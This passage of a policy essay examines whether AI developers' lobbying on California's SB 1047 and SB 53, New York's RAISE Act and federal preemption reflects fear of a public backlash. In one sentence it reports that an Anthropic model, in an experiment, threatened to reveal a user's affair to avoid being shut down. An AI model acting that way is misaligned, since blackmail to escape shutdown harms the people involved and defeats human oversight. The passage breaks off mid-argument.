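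In the letter, Anthropic gave two reasons for wanting a law at all. It argued that AI models would probably soon be capable of catastrophic harm, and that private companies did not have adequate incentives to manage the danger. It did not warn that an accident would lead to worse rules.

Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement. It argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so a state agency might well guess wrong and impose burdensome rules that did no good. As evidence, it said that its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months writing the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the company found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product.

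Anthropic proposed that each developer be required to publish a protocol but be free to decide what went into it. Before a disaster, the state could act only against a company that failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. In exchange, a company whose weak protocol contributed to a disaster would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic reasoned that an AI developer owes the public more care than a laptop maker does, because a developer can train its model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, while a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan one.

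This was a bigger concession than it may seem. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organization that cosponsored the bill, said in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that liability was "alien to tech" and was what the companies feared. But liability is a weak deterrent to the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. One that would go bankrupt after $50 billion in damage has no further financial reason to avoid causing $500 billion.

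Wiener liked most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurs, according to The Nation (2024). A researcher at another leading company told the magazine that safety staff there seemed broadly in favor of the bill and annoyed with Anthropic's letter.

Anthropic also made about a dozen smaller requests, many of which look like sensible drafting changes. It wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, because a very short deadline would distract the people dealing with the problem. If a court ordered a company to get rid of a dangerous model, Anthropic wanted the company to store the model securely instead of destroying it.

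Anthropic's request on whistleblowers deserves more suspicion, because outsiders learn so little about what happens inside AI companies. According to The Markup, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval, and that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. Anthropic wanted to protect only employees who reported false statements about a protocol or failures to follow it. That might still have covered Kokotajlo's case, but not an employee who thought the protocol itself was too weak. Anthropic said it worried that broader protection would encourage spurious complaints that leaked trade secrets.

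When Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21, the bill was about halfway between the earlier draft and the version the company had wanted. Amendments had removed the Frontier Model Division and barred the state from seeking fines unless there was harm or an imminent threat. Amodei, who signed the letter, told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though he was not certain.

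Companies usually put "support" or "oppose" in the subject line of such letters. Anthropic had put "support if amended" there in July, and OpenAI put "oppose" on a letter it sent the same day as Amodei's. Amodei's subject line had only the bill's number and Wiener's name. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts Anthropic as ultimately supporting the bill, which slightly overstates its support.

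Still, Amodei told the governor that the bill was probably worth having, despite disliking parts of it. He complained that the state would write binding requirements for auditors, that the attorney general could still go to court before any harm occurred, and that the legislature had ignored Anthropic's requests on incident reports, cloud customers and whistleblowers. Several of these duties went beyond Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He judged the burden "feasible" for companies like his, given the importance of averting catastrophic misuse, and he thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years.

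Amodei brought up public reactions twice, and neither passage fits a company acting on fear of a backlash against AI. The first is his warning, which Anthropic repeated in its October post, that clumsy rules would discredit the effort to prevent catastrophes. He thought the bill's backers had underrated this problem until very late, and that this partly explained the opposition to the bill. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman more plainly that badly aimed rules would waste people's time and produce a lasting consensus against regulation. He called badly designed regulation the worst enemy of people who want real accountability. These remarks express fear of a backlash against regulation more clearly than anything in the two letters.

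In the second passage, Amodei argued that a law requiring only transparency would let companies adopt very weak safety practices while facing "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval." Someone who expected public anger to devastate the industry would have little reason to call it soft, but he was writing about disapproval of one company's weak plans, which is much milder than the reaction to a disaster. Even developers that dreaded a ruinous backlash could also keep their precautions weak by free riding on those of others.

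The cynical account of Anthropic's two letters explains the July letter better than the August one. On that account, Anthropic withheld its support to get a bill that would cost it less, got much of what it wanted, and then stopped just short of supporting the bill. But once the legislature had weakened the bill, a company that cared only about its own costs could have kept quiet and let its rivals argue for a veto. Anthropic instead sent the governor a list of the bill's benefits. It said its motive was concern about the harm itself, though, so the August letter is better evidence of that concern than of fear of a backlash.

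Anthropic had also predicted that a slimmer bill would win over more of its opponents. The trade associations, at least, still opposed the bill after it was amended. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), whose members include Google and Meta, told Newsom in September that the amendments had not significantly improved it. NetChoice (2024), another industry group, and its co-signers acknowledged that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but objected that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Anthropic could reply that legislators had made only half the changes it requested.

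### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener from the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He supported the goal of developing frontier models safely but argued that the federal government should set the rules for them. He said the federal government had the experts on weapons of mass destruction and that states would compete with it for scarce staff. He also warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He did not mention a backlash of either kind.

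Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* that the company had taken four pages to state its only criticism. OpenAI did object to state officials being the ones to enforce rules about biological and nuclear weapons, but it did not argue that any particular safety measure was useless or too expensive.

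The federal government knows more about these weapons than California does, and a company could sincerely prefer one competent regulator. But Kwon cited three bills in Congress as examples of OpenAI's support, and none of the measures he described would have restricted OpenAI. They would back the federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. Predictions like his about engineers have also been wrong before. Wiener recalled that technology companies had said everyone would leave California if it passed its 2018 privacy law, and they didn't.

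A company that feared a backlash against AI should have seen some value in a moderate law, even an imperfect state law, but Kwon did not weigh that benefit. OpenAI may have expected Congress to act in time, or may not have thought the threat of a backlash was serious enough to affect its position.

Meta had more at stake than its rivals because it lets anyone download and modify its Llama models. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would impose "unrealistic obligations" on developers who release models this way, and that the safety tests it required had no existing benchmarks. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described the letter as the first time Meta had publicly undermined state regulation of AI.

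Part of Sherman's objection no longer applied by August. The final bill required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, so Meta would not have had to shut down copies of Llama on other people's computers. But Meta would still have had to take reasonable care over what others could do with Llama by spending up to $10 million on further training. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models on their own servers, would mostly have escaped that burden. This difference is enough to explain Meta's opposition without a hidden motive. Meta's point about missing benchmarks was also close to Anthropic's point about missing best practices.

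At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks. A month later, Meta was opposing SB 1047, which would have made such promises enforceable. Its opposition is at least a reason to give the promise less weight, though a company can keep a promise and still object to a law on the same subject, especially one that goes further.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the least favorable places in the world to develop and deploy AI. Like Meta and Microsoft, it said little about the whistleblower protections, even in a long letter. The Markup and the Washington Examiner quoted neither Google nor Meta warning of a backlash. Both companies argued that the bill would damage innovation, as we would expect whether they were protecting their business or honestly thought the bill was bad.

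Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported the bill in a public post in late August. He called it a tough call and said he had long favored regulating AI like any other product that might endanger the public. The reason he gave was the danger itself, not a backlash. xAI had not yet published a safety framework, so the bill would have required more new work from it than from Anthropic, which makes his support look like it went against xAI's interest. But Musk was also suing OpenAI at the time, and he may have thought that delays and audits would hurt OpenAI more than xAI because it had more products to protect. The post took little effort, and he didn't bargain over the details as Anthropic had, so it is hard to tell whether he would have been happy to live under the law.

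### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with some of the industry's arguments and rejected the rest. He objected to judging models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

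Newsom disagreed that California should leave national security risks to the federal government, which had been OpenAI's central argument. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

The backlash argument also implies that rules should come before an accident, and Newsom said this while vetoing the bill. Almost anyone can agree with it, since agreeing commits them to very little until they have to accept particular rules. Newsom's reasons deserve the same suspicion as the companies'. A few months earlier he had warned publicly against overregulating AI, so he may have cared more about keeping the industry in California than about the dangers of small models.

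Anthropic published its fullest statement of the backlash argument in an October 2024 post, a month after the veto, when no bill was pending to bargain over. If the company had valued the argument only for winning votes, July and August would have been better times to use it. But the next legislative session was only a few months away, so the timing is weak evidence either way.

### A cheaper law in 2025

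After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for SB 53. The bill's largest duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models passed SB 1047's computing threshold. These companies would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they released a new model. The state would specify only the topics the framework had to cover.

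According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill during the year to address its opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The table sets Anthropic's requests of July 2024 beside the two bills.

| Subject | Anthropic's request | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
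|---|---|---|---|
| New regulator | None | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Checks on cloud customers | None | Yes | None |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees who report false statements or a breach of the safety protocol | Employees and contractors who report violations or an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Safety employees who report violations or a catastrophic danger |
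| Liability after a catastrophe | Quality of the protocol counts in court | Quality of the protocol counts in court | No such clause |

SB 53 included most of what Anthropic had asked for, such as the 15-day deadline. Anthropic also accepted without complaint whistleblower provisions that went further than it had wanted in 2024. These let employees report a catastrophic danger even if their company had followed its own framework.

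SB 53 lacked the liability clause, though, which Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal. Amodei had told Newsom that transparency without harder incentives might achieve little. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the last round of cuts, it suggested three ways to build on the bill, none of which was liability. Perhaps Anthropic had concluded from the veto that it could get only a modest law, or perhaps it had never much wanted liability, the expensive part of its proposal. SB 53 does at least include fines for companies that break their own frameworks, so it goes a little beyond disclosure.

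Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. By its own account, the law would require little change from it, so its endorsement is weak evidence about its motives. The main new constraint was that Anthropic could no longer quietly weaken its framework, because a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It would also have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models.

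Anthropic presented this loss of freedom as an advantage. It argued that without a law, competition would give developers more and more reason to cut back on safety and disclosure. A company that feared it would give in to that pressure might sincerely want a law to prevent it, but a company that already paid for the tests might also want its competitors to have to pay for them.

Anthropic's endorsement also contains the only clear appeal to a backlash in the company's letters and statements on the two bills. Near the end, the company wrote that the question was whether society would develop AI governance "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow." It did not say what the reaction would be or how it would hurt Anthropic. Anthropic may well have believed the sentence, but it reads like a closing slogan, and the case for the bill would be just as strong without it.

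OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 without taking a position on SB 53 by name. It asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, so the arrangement would have required almost nothing new of it. It argued mainly from competition with China and the burden of conflicting state rules. Filing the same information with several governments makes nobody safer, which is a fair argument for the proposal. But the code and the agreement were not equivalent, and a developer could have chosen the less demanding one.

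The final bill partly adopted this idea. It let California's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal standard instead, if that standard was at least as strict.

In 2024 the technology trade group CCIA complained to Newsom that SB 1047 would expose developers to too much liability. SB 53 had no liability clause and was much milder in other ways, but CCIA still joined the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another technology trade group, in opposing it unless legislators made more changes. Some of their requests were reasonable, such as more time to investigate before reporting an incident and clearer rules for models that outsiders had modified.

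They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, though it is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could face it. And they objected that the bill was too lenient on smaller developers, when a year earlier opponents of SB 1047 had warned that its costs would cripple startups. The groups said they had held their view in 2024 as well, and Newsom's experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. Still, a legislator trying to satisfy both complaints would have had to cover small companies without burdening them, which leaves very little a law could require of anyone.

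Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. By then the law had no audits or shutdown requirement, and developers mostly just had to explain what they were doing before releasing a model. Because the state had reduced its requirements, Meta's change of tone doesn't show that it had become more worried about a backlash or anything else.

In 2025, New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which also required safety frameworks and incident reports but set higher fines than California, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating the maximum fines down to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic had asked California to replace the same deadline with 15 days.

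## What developers asked for on federal preemption of state laws

Companies that disliked California's and New York's AI bills ended up with milder laws in both states. Congress could give them much more relief from state regulation, because it can preempt the laws of all fifty states at once.

The terms a company would accept in exchange for preemption are some evidence of its motives. If it fears a backlash, it has reason to want credible rules in place before an accident, since they would restrain careless rivals and might calm legislators afterward. A federal law as strong as the state laws it replaced would suit it well. If the company simply wants few rules, it gains most from a moratorium that blocks state laws without replacing them.

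A rough calculation shows how these interests can conflict. The invented company from earlier faces a 10% chance of a serious accident and would lose $10 billion under harsh rules. Suppose a moratorium would save it $150 million in compliance costs under state laws, and that harsh rules follow an accident 40% of the time if moderate laws already exist and 60% of the time if there are none. The moratorium then adds 0.10 × 0.20 × $10 billion, or $200 million, to the company's expected loss. That is more than it saves, so the company should oppose it. If the chance of an accident is only 5%, the moratorium adds $100 million, and the company should support it.

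Support for a bare moratorium is evidence against a strong fear of backlash, but a company that fears a backlash a little could still want the moratorium. A company might also think that moderate laws do nothing to calm a frightened legislature, in which case the moratorium would only save it money.

### The case against fifty sets of rules

Supporters of preemption reasonably reply that complying with many different state laws is expensive and may not make anyone safer. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, quoted in Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, said that even fifty laws limited to transparency would be a burden and could make AI models harder to understand.

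State laws can also be bad in themselves. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, cites legislators in Utah and Washington who want AI companion services to remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are using an AI companion. Nobody knows whether the reminders would help, and people who see them constantly may start to ignore more important warnings. Frazier complains that many state AI laws do too little to gather evidence on whether they work, and have no expiry date that would force legislators to check.

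If that is right, some states are already writing the clumsy rules that companies say they fear, and preemption would protect against them. A company could sincerely believe this.

But the cost of a patchwork of state laws is easy to overstate for the largest developers. A company that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents, for example, should have little trouble meeting California's longer one. Compliance gets expensive when two states define the same thing differently, or when one state requires what another forbids. Smaller companies have fewer lawyers to handle these conflicts, though SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt them from the heaviest duties. Frazier notes that startups dispute how much those exemptions help them.

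The patchwork argument also supports having one national rule. It doesn't support having none, which is what Congress considered first.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a moratorium on state AI rules as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill. According to Reason, the provision would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any rule aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Senate Republicans rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, because they were passing the bill under a procedure that allows only budget matters.

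The moratorium came with no federal safety rules. The Financial Times reported that June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Chip Pickering, who ran INCOMPAS, a trade group those companies belonged to, defended it as good for American leadership and for the race against China. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the patchwork of state rules wasn't working and would hurt the United States in its competition with China. Their public arguments were about economic and national strength, not about how the public might react to an accident.

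Amodei opposed the moratorium in a New York Times essay on June 5, arguing that it would stop states from acting but provide no federal policy. He wanted Congress and the White House to set a transparency standard for AI companies, and states to be free to pass narrow transparency laws in the meantime. He was willing to let a federal standard replace the state laws once there was one.

He described an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down, and he warned about cyberattacks and biological weapons. As with SB 1047, Anthropic argued mainly from the harm AI might do rather than from fear of a backlash.

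Neil Chilson, one of the analysts who later criticized the unexplained order against Anthropic's models, thought Amodei had misdescribed the choice before Congress. According to Reason, Chilson said the choice was between a light federal transparency rule and intrusive state regimes, because the leading state proposals included audits, consumer disclosures and sometimes criminal penalties. Many state bills did go beyond transparency, but the moratorium contained no transparency rule, so Congress didn't face that choice.

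On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Anthropic could have stayed quiet and, if the moratorium had passed, gotten the same relief from state laws as its rivals. Opposing the moratorium also hurt the company politically, at least by Amodei's account. In a long post on X in December 2026, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), he wrote that parts of the government had been hostile to Anthropic partly because of its fights over AI regulation. He has a stake in this claim, but it is easy to believe that a company would be treated worse for defying the party in power.

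Still, the kind of state law that Amodei wanted to protect would have placed little burden on Anthropic, like SB 53. His opposition to preemption is fairly good evidence that Anthropic wanted some rules to exist, but weaker evidence of why it wanted them.

### The defense bill and the executive order

That November, Republican leaders again circulated language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). This time they sought to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In early December, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, combined the patchwork and national security arguments, saying that regulation by individual states would bring the industry to a halt and endanger national security. Congressional leaders left the language out of the bill.

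President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States that kept such laws risked losing some of their broadband money. The order also called for draft federal legislation that would leave state child safety laws alone.

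An order of this kind can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even if EPIC is right, the order could still discourage states from passing new laws, since defending one in court is expensive and losing broadband money would hurt.

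This kind of preemption is a poor choice for a company that fears a backlash. It offers a few years of weaker state enforcement, but it creates no rules that might prevent an accident or reassure the public after one, and the next president could withdraw it.

Amodei says that Anthropic put substantial resources into fighting each federal attempt at preemption. He says that most of this work was private, and that for each essay he published there were many similar efforts the public didn't see. He also says that Anthropic funded opposition to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against AI regulation. Outsiders cannot easily check the private work, but his public essay from June 2025 is consistent with his account.

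### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

The main proposals of 2026 offered more in return for preemption. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law. With such a short limit, companies would soon face state regulation again if Congress had done a bad job.

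One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of the draft in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers.

Large technology companies kept lobbying Congress to preempt state AI rules. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, found that a dozen congressional aides, including staff of the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force, had flown to Austin on an industry-funded trip. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies lobbying for preemption. The trip doesn't show what the companies would have accepted in exchange. Most of the companies named sell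 chips, computers or phones and don't train frontier models, so their interest in preemption probably has little to do with a catastrophic accident.

Senators were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a September draft would have overridden state AI laws, given AI companies a legal duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that same month that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go, although it remained the most likely route to a law that year.

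This is close to the deal that a company with a strong fear of backlash should want. It would get one set of rules, written before a disaster, that also bound its rivals. A company that had asked for preemption only to avoid regulation would probably lose interest once preemption came with a duty of care. The Senate talks were therefore a better test of companies' motives than the moratorium, but only if companies said publicly which version they would accept, as Anthropic did.

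### Anthropic's terms and its October draft

Anthropic's condition for federal preemption has become stricter over time. The transparency law it proposed in October 2024 would have met its condition then, and a federal transparency standard would still have been enough in June 2025.

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted much more. Its policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) accepted preemption only if Congress passed a rigorous federal regime that "meets or exceeds" the framework's strongest measures, which included outside evaluations and a way for the government to stop dangerous models. Even then, federal law would displace state law only in the specific areas Congress had chosen to take over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Courts would read unclear wording in the states' favor, and a company that obeyed the federal rules could still face claims under state law.

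Anthropic attributed the change to the speed of AI progress. Its summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that transparency alone was no longer enough and that the government needed more power to block models than any proposal then in Congress would have given it. Anthropic's stronger demands could reflect concern about the harm itself or fear of a backlash, since the danger and the political threat were both growing in 2026.

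Four months later Anthropic seemed to ask for less in exchange for supporting preemption. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The table compares the draft's terms with the June framework, based on accounts of the draft in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

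| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier AI | Preempted only in areas covered by a federal regime at least as strong as the framework | Preempted on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| Outside evaluators | Government standards, and possibly licenses | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Several options, including direct agency orders and lawsuits | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
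| State power to stop a model | Kept, unless Congress expressly takes over that function | Blocked where the reason is catastrophic risk |
| Other state laws | Child safety, consumer protection and liability laws survive | Child safety and civil rights laws survive |

The draft would have displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both of which Anthropic had supported. It would also have displaced Illinois's SB 315. In his December post, Amodei said Anthropic had played a key role in passing the country's strongest AI law, in Illinois.

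Hashim considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which also preempted state laws on frontier AI but set standards for evaluators. He thought the draft had better provisions on company security and on models that escape their developers' control. His larger complaint was that it gave Commerce no power to set stricter standards later. Because the draft also blocked the states from acting, only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules.

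In 2025, Anthropic had objected to blocking state laws without a federal policy. This draft contained one, but it might soon be out of date.

The court procedure drew the angriest responses. To block a model under the draft, Commerce would have needed to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would have owed no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have had to consider the harm to the developer from blocking the model. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He concluded that the draft probably made dangerous models harder to stop than existing law did.

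Lawsuits were one of the options in the June framework, so that part of the draft was not a secret reversal. Amodei's December post also defends court review in general. He argues that officials with unlimited power to block models may never develop a careful process and may end up approving too much, while officials who must justify their decisions to a judge tend to be more rigorous. That is plausible, but it supports requiring officials to give reasons more than it supports having courts give those reasons no weight.

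Hashim's explanation was different. He thought Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after a capricious administration had targeted it. If the June order against Anthropic's models shaped the draft, then fear of a hostile government reaction changed what Anthropic did, because it led the company to seek limits on the government's power to stop its models. The draft's critics think those limits would have made the public less safe.

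We can't confirm this from the draft alone. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft left the government's export control and other national security powers in place. The June order had relied on export controls, so the draft might not have prevented a repeat of the episode that supposedly inspired it. A company worried about overreach could still want to establish the principle that officials must go to court.

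### Four days of criticism

Anthropic at first supported the bill as written. A spokesperson told Politico that it represented the June framework's proposals and that Congress should act on them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within four days, Cimino had acknowledged problems with the preemption language and promised to revise it.

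*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Cimino's statement. Cimino said Anthropic had argued since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. This overstates the 2024 proposal, which asked for far less than Anthropic wants today. He also said a revised draft would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

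That would leave the states with more than the framework required. In June, Anthropic had said a strong federal law could completely take over the licensing of evaluators. The criticism therefore pushed Anthropic beyond its earlier position, at least in what it promised.

Cimino said the reason for offering preemption was tactical, because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't restrain regulation somewhere, and a bill without preemption might not advance. He didn't mention an accident or public anger. Mowshowitz replied that the draft's federal standard wasn't strong enough to justify preempting state laws, and that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterward.

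*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that the preemption clause in Anthropic's draft added to officials' confusion, because the company had broadly opposed preemption, and that its partial retreat made them trust it less. Anthropic replied that it had always opposed preemption unless rigorous federal rules came with it. This is technically correct, but its own draft didn't clearly meet that condition.

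Calvin included the draft in a list of actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's stated concern for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Amodei's reply. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the draft better, but he listed choices that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, including its work on SB 53 and its safeguards against biological weapons. He said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

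In December Amodei gave a fuller account, which 凤凰网 translated. He wrote that congressional offices had asked to see the June framework as a bill and that Anthropic wanted to show it was serious. He admitted that the preemption language was too broad and that the draft looked like a complete bill when Anthropic had meant it as one piece of a larger effort. He also wrote that he hadn't read the draft. He said that if Anthropic had been trying hard to pass it, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, as he had done with SB 1047.

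This may well be true, but it fits awkwardly with the spokesperson's first statement that Congress should act on the proposals. It also means the person who had publicly opposed the 2025 moratorium didn't check the clause that would have overridden state laws.

The leak gave outsiders a rare look at what a developer requests in private. Anthropic took a laxer position on evaluators and state powers in private than in public, which suggests it was seeking favorable rules. Amodei insists that the company advocates the same things everywhere, and bad drafting is a believable explanation for one lapse. I would expect a company using its framework as cover for seeking such rules to defend the draft for longer than four days, although the leak left it little choice but to drop it.

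The people who forced the change were mostly AI safety advocates. Their anger can hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt Meta, because Anthropic recruits people and wins customers partly on its reputation for safety. Anthropic's quick retreat is evidence that it responds to criticism from people it cares about, but not necessarily that it fears a public backlash.

### A floor for the states to build on

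In November Amodei asked for nearly the opposite of the draft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that any federal bill should be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm.

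A federal floor sets a minimum for the whole country and lets any state demand more. State laws could still differ, because each state could add its own requirements. Amodei was giving up much of what companies usually want from preemption. The words "primarily" and "most" leave room for exceptions, and until Anthropic names them we can't tell how much it has conceded. In his December post, Amodei repeats the commitment and promises that Anthropic will support state and federal bills that fit these principles, or propose amendments to them.

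Amodei explains the politics behind this most clearly in the same post, where he again describes a backlash against regulation. He thinks AI safety advocates pushed too strong a version of SB 1047 and made the issue too partisan, which unintentionally helped an anti-regulation coalition that shaped the politics of 2025 and 2026. On his account, Anthropic spent those two years mostly defending against that coalition, and accepted the modest laws it could get so that stronger ones could follow. A company that wanted weak rules would give the same explanation for endorsing them, so it matters whether Anthropic now backs the stronger bills.

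Anthropic may soon have chances to do that. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the Democratic gains in the midterm elections, but thinks those gains may produce a federal standard. Amodei's proposals have so far had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

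### What OpenAI offered in return

OpenAI has asked for preemption more consistently than Anthropic and offered less in return. In a March 2025 proposal to the White House, it suggested a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Participating companies would share what they knew with the government in exchange for relief from state AI laws. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. OpenAI argued that burdensome state laws would help China.

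A voluntary partnership is a weak substitute for a law because the companies most likely to cause an accident could decline to join. A company that feared a backlash over a rival's mistake should have worried about that. OpenAI could reply that relief from state laws would give companies a strong reason to join, but the partnership could still require little of them.

Altman made a similar request to a Senate committee that May. He said it would be hard to comply with fifty different sets of rules and asked for a single federal framework with a light touch. Two years earlier, when AI safety was a popular cause in Washington, he had urged lawmakers to consider oversight and standards set by several governments together. Both requests would move authority away from the states, but only the later one, made when a new administration wanted less regulation, asked for a light touch.

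OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom asked California to defer to agreements that OpenAI had already signed. As in the other cases, OpenAI wanted to deal with one national authority and accepted no new binding duty in return.

By October 2026 Lehane was writing about the need to raise standards for governing frontier AI. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, responded that OpenAI's proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to block the states from regulating, according to Curi. Bores has an interest in the dispute because broad preemption would override his law. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had worked with both parties, the administration and state governments around the country, but this answer doesn't address his charge.

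The record since 2025 mostly supports Bores on preemption. It doesn't show that OpenAI wants no rules, since OpenAI may have been sincere when it said during the debate over SB 1047 that it preferred to rely on federal expertise. But a company that held that view and feared a backlash would have good reason to say exactly which federal duties it would accept.

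## The charge that safety fears serve to win favourable rules

Bores suspects OpenAI of wanting too little regulation. Other critics accuse AI companies, especially Anthropic, of wanting strict regulation because it would hurt their competitors more than it would hurt them. According to these critics, the companies talk about danger to win support for these rules.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the Trump administration's AI czar, made the best-known version of this charge in October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering." He also held it mainly responsible for state AI laws that he said were damaging startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack perplexing.

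A month later, Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* argued that rich companies can afford to comply with regulations that keep out newcomers who can't. It also argued that Amodei was wrong to predict huge job losses, but even if he was, he may have believed his prediction.

In full, the argument goes like this:

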